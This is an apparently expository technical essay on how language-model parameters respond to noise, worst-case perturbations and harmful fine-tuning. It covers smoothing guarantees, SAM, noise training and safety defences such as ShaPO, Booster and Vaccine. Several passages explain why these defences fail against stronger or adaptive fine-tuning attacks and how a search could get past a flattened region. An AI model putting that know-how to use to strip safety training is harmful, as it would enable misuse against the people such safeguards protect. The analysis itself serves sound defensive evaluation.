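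Reusing a direction can also make plots of fine-tuning misleading. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues took the direction from the original model to a fine-tuned one, rescaled it to length √d and plotted scores along it. For a run on AdvBench, they listed a distance of 26.9 between the two models, which corresponds to α = 0.0003. With a spacing of 0.0005, the first plotted point would already lie beyond the fine-tuned model, so the plot would show the effect of moving the parameters further in that direction than training did. This could partly explain why the first version described harmful fine-tuning as destroying every ability and the published version did not, although the training settings may also have differed.

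### Rescaled scores

Chen and colleagues rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a multiple-choice score that falls from 0.70 to 0.25, the level of guessing, covers the same height as a coding score that falls from 0.89 to zero. A score that fell only from 0.70 to 0.68 would also cover that height.

The height of a rescaled curve therefore doesn't show how large the damage is. Rescaling can also make different benchmarks look alike. The four worst-case curves overlap completely, but any four scores would overlap after rescaling if each had its best value at α = 0 and its own constant lower value everywhere else. The overlap isn't evidence that the perturbation damages all four abilities equally.

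The overlap suggests that the perturbed models may have stopped giving usable answers. A model that guessed among MMLU's four options would score around 25%, with small differences between perturbations that would remain after rescaling. A perfectly flat curve suggests that every damaged point has the same score, most likely zero, and a model usually scores below chance only when it fails to give usable answers. The raw scores and a few sample outputs would show whether the perturbed models write nonsense.

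Sample outputs matter most for AdvBench, because two reasonable scoring rules could give opposite safety results for the same broken model. Nonsense gets the worst possible score if the rule only checks for refusals, but the best if it checks whether a reply would help someone do harm.

### How to locate the edge

The edge could lie anywhere from far below 0.071 to the first plotted point. An evenly spaced plot starting at 0.071 would need about 7,000 points on each side to reach 502, the distance at which random noise brings the coding score to zero. A logarithmic grid, on which each distance is a fixed multiple of the last, can cover distances from 0.01 to 1,000 with 26 points, at five points for every tenfold increase.

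A measurement on such a grid could work as follows:

1. Run a new worst-case search at each radius, with the same number of steps and restarts every time.
2. Test the best perturbation on questions that the search did not use.
3. Plot the average likelihood of correct answers and the raw benchmark score at each radius, on separate axes.
4. Repeat the tests with random perturbations of the same lengths.
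5. Add more radii wherever the score changes quickly.

The searches would use ten restarts of 20 steps at each of 26 radii, with 100,000 tokens per step. This would take about as much computation as training on 520 million tokens, which is small compared with pre-training. At the smallest radii, the parameters would have to stay in 32-bit precision so that rounding did not erase the perturbation.

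For open-ended answers, likelihood and score can both mislead, because likelihood depends on a fixed wording and score depends on a threshold. Researchers could also sample 100 answers to each question and count how many are correct. This count would show a fall from 95 to 60 even if the model's most probable answer stayed correct, and it would include correct answers that are worded differently.

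Rescaling each perturbation and testing it at the other radii would show how much reusing a direction changes the curve. If a perturbation found at radius 10 and rescaled to radius 1 did as much harm as one found at radius 1, a single direction would be enough to trace the worst case over that range. If it did much less, we could infer little about the worst case at smaller radii from the shape of a curve along one direction.

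One could measure how abrupt the collapse is, regardless of the axis range, by dividing the distance at which the score falls to 10% of its peak by the distance at which it falls to 90%. In random directions, this ratio is about 1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B's coding score. A similar ratio for the worst-case searches would mean that the cliff is a smaller version of the basin. A ratio close to 1 would indicate a much more sudden collapse, provided that the searches worked equally well on both sides of the edge. A search that fails just below some radius and succeeds just above it would create an artificial cliff there.

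## Guarantees and training methods that limit the damage

A worst-case search can't show that a model is safe, because a stronger search might still break it, but a mathematical guarantee can rule out such damage. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive for language models covers only very small parameter changes, so researchers also try to train models to withstand perturbations.

### Randomised smoothing of parameters

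*Randomised smoothing* adds fresh Gaussian noise to the parameters each time someone uses the model. If S(θ) is a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of σ in each parameter, the smoothed model's average score is

$$\bar S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[S(\theta+\epsilon)]$$

The ordinary score can drop from 1 to 0 over an arbitrarily short distance, but the smoothed score can't. If θ moves by much less than σ, the noisy copies before and after the move are almost the same collection of networks, so their average scores are almost equal.

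Chen and colleagues make this precise with two theorems, which they take from earlier work on adding noise to a network's inputs. For every perturbation δ,

$$\bar S(\theta+\delta)\ \ge\ \bar S(\theta)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

$$\bar S(\theta+\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. They call the first bound the weak law and the second the strong law. Both hold in the worst direction as well as in a typical one, so high resistance to random noise limits the worst-case damage to the smoothed model.

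Their main example is the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, with σ = 0.003 and an average noisy score of at least 0.9. The table shows the lowest score that each bound allows:

| Distance moved | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 | 0 | 0.00 |

Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the stronger guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28σ, or 0.0038. Fine-tuning on harmful requests moved the model 0.071, about 18 times as far. At that distance, the bound is too low to rule out a complete loss of safety.

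If σ were 0.03, the other value the paper gives, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.038, still only about half the distance of the harmful fine-tuning run.

Chen and colleagues also list a "guaranteed region" of 0.01 for this model. With σ = 0.003, the model would need a noisy score of about 0.9996 to guarantee a score of 0.5 at that distance. They acknowledge that all the fine-tuning runs they measured fall outside this region. More sampling would help only a little. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies in their test had passed, the guarantee would have fallen to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012.

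### Why the guaranteed distance is so short

Noise with σ = 0.003 moves a model with seven billion parameters a distance of about 251. The guaranteed distance is about 0.0038, which is 65,000 times shorter, because the noise spreads over billions of directions and typically moves the model only 0.003 in any one of them. A perturbation of 0.0038 in a single direction is therefore larger than the typical noise in that direction.

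A simple case shows that the strong law is the best possible bound from the noisy score alone. Suppose the parameter space has a flat boundary at a distance of 0.0038 from θ, and every network scores 1 on the near side and 0 on the far side. With σ = 0.003, 90% of the noisy copies land on the near side, so the noisy score is 0.9 even though networks just over 0.0038 away can score 0. If an attacker moves θ straight to the boundary, half the copies fall on each side and the noisy score drops to 0.5, exactly the value the bound gives.

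More noise doesn't necessarily extend the guarantee, because it also lowers the score. At a noise level of σ = 0.003, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score is 0.80, which would keep the guarantee above 0.5 up to a distance of 0.0025. At σ = 0.0045, the score is 0.54 and the distance shrinks to 0.00045. To guarantee a safety score of 0.5 at a distance of 0.071, the model would have to score 0.9 under noise of σ = 0.055, which is nearly three times the size of a parameter of 0.02.

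### The unsmoothed model

Both theorems apply to the average over noisy copies, not to the fine-tuned model itself. The exact parameters θ + δ could score 0 even if almost every noisy copy around them scored 1, because a single point contributes nothing to the average. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could add noise before running them, but someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards has no reason to add noise.

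Averaging many copies also takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once and keeping the result. They report that a single draw works about as well in practice, and in support they cite a theorem that limits how far one draw can fall below the average. The limit is proportional to the fastest rate at which the unsmoothed score can change. A right-or-wrong score changes in jumps, so this rate has no finite value and the theorem gives no useful limit. The average score still gives a weaker limit. If it is 0.9, at most 20% of draws can score below 0.5.

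The paper's abstract states that the size of a basin limits the harm from any fine-tuning, "including the adversarial ones". This is true of the smoothed model, but the limit is too weak to be useful at the distances in the paper's fine-tuning experiments.

### Putting the search inside training

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current parameters. To make a network less sensitive to perturbations, training can instead lower the highest loss nearby:

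$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

A 20-step search before every update would make training take about 21 times as much computation. In 2020, Foret and colleagues proposed *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which replaces the search with a single ℓ2 step of length ρ along the gradient. SAM then computes a second gradient at the perturbed parameters and uses it to update the original ones. Each update needs two forward and backward passes, so training takes about twice the usual computation.

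For a small ρ, the loss after this step is about L(θ) + ρ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, so SAM penalises steep slopes. In the two-parameter valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, suppose the parameters are 0.01 from the minimum in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. The gradient is (1, 0.1). After a SAM step of length 0.05, it is about (6, 0.105). The SAM step therefore makes the update about six times as large in the steep direction and hardly changes it in the flat one.

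SAM can't flatten this valley, because its curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network the curvature varies, and the stronger push can move training toward flatter regions. But SAM searches for the worst perturbation with a single step, which may find much less damage than a full search. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that, because of this approximation, SAM in effect minimises something between worst-case and average sharpness.

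### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues proposed *adversarial weight perturbation* in 2020 for image classifiers that must withstand attacks on their inputs. For each batch, the method attacks the images and then perturbs the parameters to raise the loss on the attacked images. It computes the gradient at the perturbed parameters, removes the perturbation and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Each layer's perturbation must stay within a ball.

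In tests by Yu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at the end of training was 54.6% with this method and 45.1% without it. They also tried perturbations from one eighth to eight times the usual radius. Small ones helped, but large ones made the classifiers considerably less robust to input attacks. The researchers suggest that the network has to use some of its capacity to resist the larger parameter changes. If so, designers can't protect a model against larger changes simply by training with a larger radius.

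*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* separately tests how well adversarial weight perturbation protects the parameters. A worst-case search raised the robust loss by 6.48 in an ordinary adversarially trained network, but by only 2.68 in one trained with adversarial weight perturbation. Retraining the ordinary network changed its result by far less than this difference, so the drop probably reflects a real improvement.

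Seven other methods in the comparison did better than training against worst-case perturbations, although they didn't search for damaging parameter changes during training. AutoAugment did best, and label noise, which deliberately gives some training images the wrong label, reduced the rise to 0.93. Other training methods can therefore also remove steep directions.

The improvement may also hold only at short distances. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss much farther along adversarial directions, the network trained with weight perturbation looked particularly sharp.

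### Training on random noise

Chen and colleagues propose a simpler method, the *Gaussian-augmented optimiser*. It adds random noise to the parameters, computes the gradient at the noisy parameters and applies it to the original ones. Each update needs only one forward and backward pass. They used the method, with noise of σ = 0.01, to train a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared this model with versions trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, with SAM, and with continuous dropout, which randomly rescales the signals inside the network.

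The table shows the loss on OpenWebText (the pre-training data) before any change, after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.035, and after fine-tuning on other data. The noise moved the parameters a distance of about 394, while fine-tuning moved them about 3.9. C4 is a collection of web text.

| Training method | No change | Noise | Fine-tuned on C4 | On mathematics | On code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
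| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, σ = 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

Noise training gave the lowest loss under the largest noise, 3.52 compared with 7.41 for AdamW and 5.01 for the better version of SAM. (The paper's text gives 5.01 for SAM with ρ = 0.1, but that figure is for ρ = 1.) Noise training also gave the lowest loss after fine-tuning over this distance on all three datasets. Its loss on the unperturbed model was slightly higher, but this gap shrank to 0.03 in a longer pre-training run of 300,000 steps.

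SAM did better over shorter distances. When fine-tuning on C4 had moved the parameters a distance of only 1.7, the loss was 3.59 with SAM at ρ = 1, 3.84 with noise training and 6.26 with AdamW. This may be because SAM had trained against steps of length 1, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise is an empirical upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning, but this does not hold at equal distances in their own experiments. Fine-tuning the noise-trained model on C4 raised its loss by 3.58 over a distance of 3.9, while random noise raised it by only 0.41 over a distance 100 times as long.

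Resistance to noise doesn't always predict which model will forget less. Continuous dropout resisted the noise much better than SAM with ρ = 1, but had a higher loss after fine-tuning on mathematics and code.

### Whether noise training removes the cliff

Chen and colleagues tested the noise-trained GPT-2 with random noise and fine-tuning, but did not report a worst-case search. Their claim that noise training widens the basin is therefore well supported for random directions, but they have not shown that the training removes the cliff.

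The fine-tuning results give a lower bound on the worst case. Fine-tuning the noise-trained model on C4 raised its loss by 3.58 over a distance of 3.9, so the worst perturbation of that length must raise it by at least as much. For the AdamW model, the corresponding bound is 5.48. The smaller figure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the noise-trained model has a lower worst case, because a direct search could find a far more damaging perturbation in either model.

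There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that noise training protects against worst-case perturbations. When the noise's standard deviation σ is small, the average rise in loss is about ½σ² times the sum of all the curvatures. With σ = 0.01, a single direction with a curvature of 100 adds only 0.005 to the training loss, but a step of length 0.3 along it would raise the loss by 4.5 if the curvature stayed constant. Noise training therefore only weakly penalizes a few sharply curved directions, even though it strongly penalizes moderate curvature across millions of them.

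Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use noise to refine a model after safety training. Their method measures the loss at two opposite random perturbations and moves the parameters toward the one with the lower loss, so it needs no backward pass. It changes only the layers where noise and quantisation affect safety most. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it added about 13% to safety training time.

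The clearest improvement was under four-bit quantisation of both weights and activations, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.0% to 17.7%, as measured by one safety classifier. Under the strongest weight noise, two measures of harmful compliance fell by about one percentage point, and a third rose by about the same amount. Without the layer selection, the refinement did not change any of the three measures at this noise level. All of Liu and colleagues' tests used noise or quantisation, so they don't show how well the refined model would withstand a worst-case search.

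### Protecting the parameters that matter for safety

A search over all the parameters may put training effort into directions that have little to do with safety. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) propose ShaPO, which perturbs only a small group of neurons. They found that perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in their safety-training loss. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less.

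To find these neurons, ShaPO trains a linear classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the activations in the model's last layer. The classifier's weights give a safety direction in activation space. Each feed-forward neuron adds its own fixed vector to the activations, and ShaPO ranks the neurons by how closely their vectors align with the safety direction, whether they point along it or against it. It selects the top 1%, which account for over 90% of the worst-case rise.

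ShaPO then takes a SAM step within this group. If g_S is the gradient for the selected parameters, the perturbation and the update are

$$\delta_S=\rho\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|_2},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\delta_S)$$

ShaPO perturbs only the selected parameters, but its update can change all of them. To save computation, it applies the perturbation only once every few updates.

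Changing the parameters outside the selected group can still do damage. Suppose the 80% figure describes a short ℓ2 step of fixed length. The rise in loss is then proportional to the length of the gradient in the parameters being changed, so the selected group contains 0.8² = 64% of the gradient's squared length. The remaining parameters contain 36%. An attacker who can change any parameter could therefore avoid the protected group and, with a step of the same length, still do 60% as much damage as the best step overall.

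On four benchmarks that differed from the training data, harmful requests succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B an average of 2.1% of the time after training with Dr.DPO, the best competing method, and 1.4% after training with the basic version of ShaPO. A version of ShaPO that also uses a separate model to score the safety of answers lowered the rate to 0.7%.

More controlled comparisons suggest that the worst-case step contributes only part of this improvement. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, according to one safety classifier, when Yang and colleagues changed only the perturbed group and kept a standard training objective called direct preference optimisation:

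| Parameters perturbed | Familiar requests | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All parameters | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Perturbing only the selected neurons beat perturbing everything by just half a percentage point on the new benchmarks, and did worse on familiar requests. With the same training objective, adding the separate scoring model cut the success rate on the new benchmarks from 28.8% to 17.3%, and adding the worst-case step as well cut it to 16.0%.

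ShaPO also lowered the largest curvature among the safety-related directions to 6.2, compared with 9.5 for Dr.DPO and 15.0 for direct preference optimisation. Yang and colleagues estimate that the distance a model can move before it becomes unsafe is inversely proportional to the square root of this curvature. For the same starting loss, reducing the curvature from 9.5 to 6.2 would therefore extend this distance by 23%.

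This estimate assumes that the curvature stays constant as the parameters move, which a search over longer distances could check. ShaPO trains against a one-step parameter attack, and its main experiments test it with harmful prompts and local curvature, but not with a stronger, multi-step search over the parameters.

### Simulating a harmful update

Some defences prepare a model for the perturbation an attacker would make by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Booster simulates one step of this fine-tuning while the developer trains the model to refuse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Booster with Vaccine, which perturbs the signals inside the attention layers in the direction that most raises the safety-training loss.

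Booster first computes g_h, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. It takes a step of length r against this gradient, as an attacker would, and computes the new harmful gradient g̃_h. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them using

$$g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

where g_s is the gradient of the ordinary safety loss and λ sets the strength of the defence. For a short step, g_h − g̃_h is approximately r times the gradient of ‖g_h‖₂. Booster therefore makes the harmful slope gentler, much as SAM does for the ordinary loss, so that a first step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less.

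Akram and colleagues protected Llama-2-7B with Booster, Vaccine or a combination of the two, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, all three versions refused every harmful request in the test. Afterwards, the refusal rate was 50% with Booster, 30% with Vaccine and 20% with the combination. The combined version produced the safest text according to an automated moderation score, even though it refused least often.

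The experiment is too small to rank the defences. It used ten test prompts and one run for each main result. A second run of the combined method retained 40% of refusals instead of 20%. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison, so we can't tell how much any of the defences helped.

The attack went further than the single step that Booster had simulated, but it used fixed settings. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker did not adapt to the defence, and they did not try a worst-case search. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a poor choice of Vaccine's perturbation strength or Booster's simulated step size can make the defence fail.

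### Why one simulated step may not be enough

A defence can flatten the slope at the current parameters but leave a steep drop a short distance away. Suppose moving one parameter by x lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.01x + 50x². At x = 0 the slope is only 0.01, so a defence judged by the slope there would seem to have worked. With a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker's first step lowers this loss by 0.0000015. But each step is twice as long as the last, and after ten steps the loss has fallen by 0.52.

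This may help explain why defences often do better in their designers' tests than in other people's. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers often report that a defence survives thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken under continued training.

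The *TamperBench* toolkit tries many training settings for each combination of attack and model, because a defence that stops an attack at one learning rate may fail at another. Trying several step sizes and restarts in a worst-case search serves the same purpose.

Projected gradient descent could make these tests harder still by starting some searches outside the region the defence has flattened. In the example, the slope at x = 0.01 is 1.01, about 100 times the slope at the original parameters. A search starting at x = 0.01 would find the drop almost immediately, whereas a short search from x = 0 could miss it.
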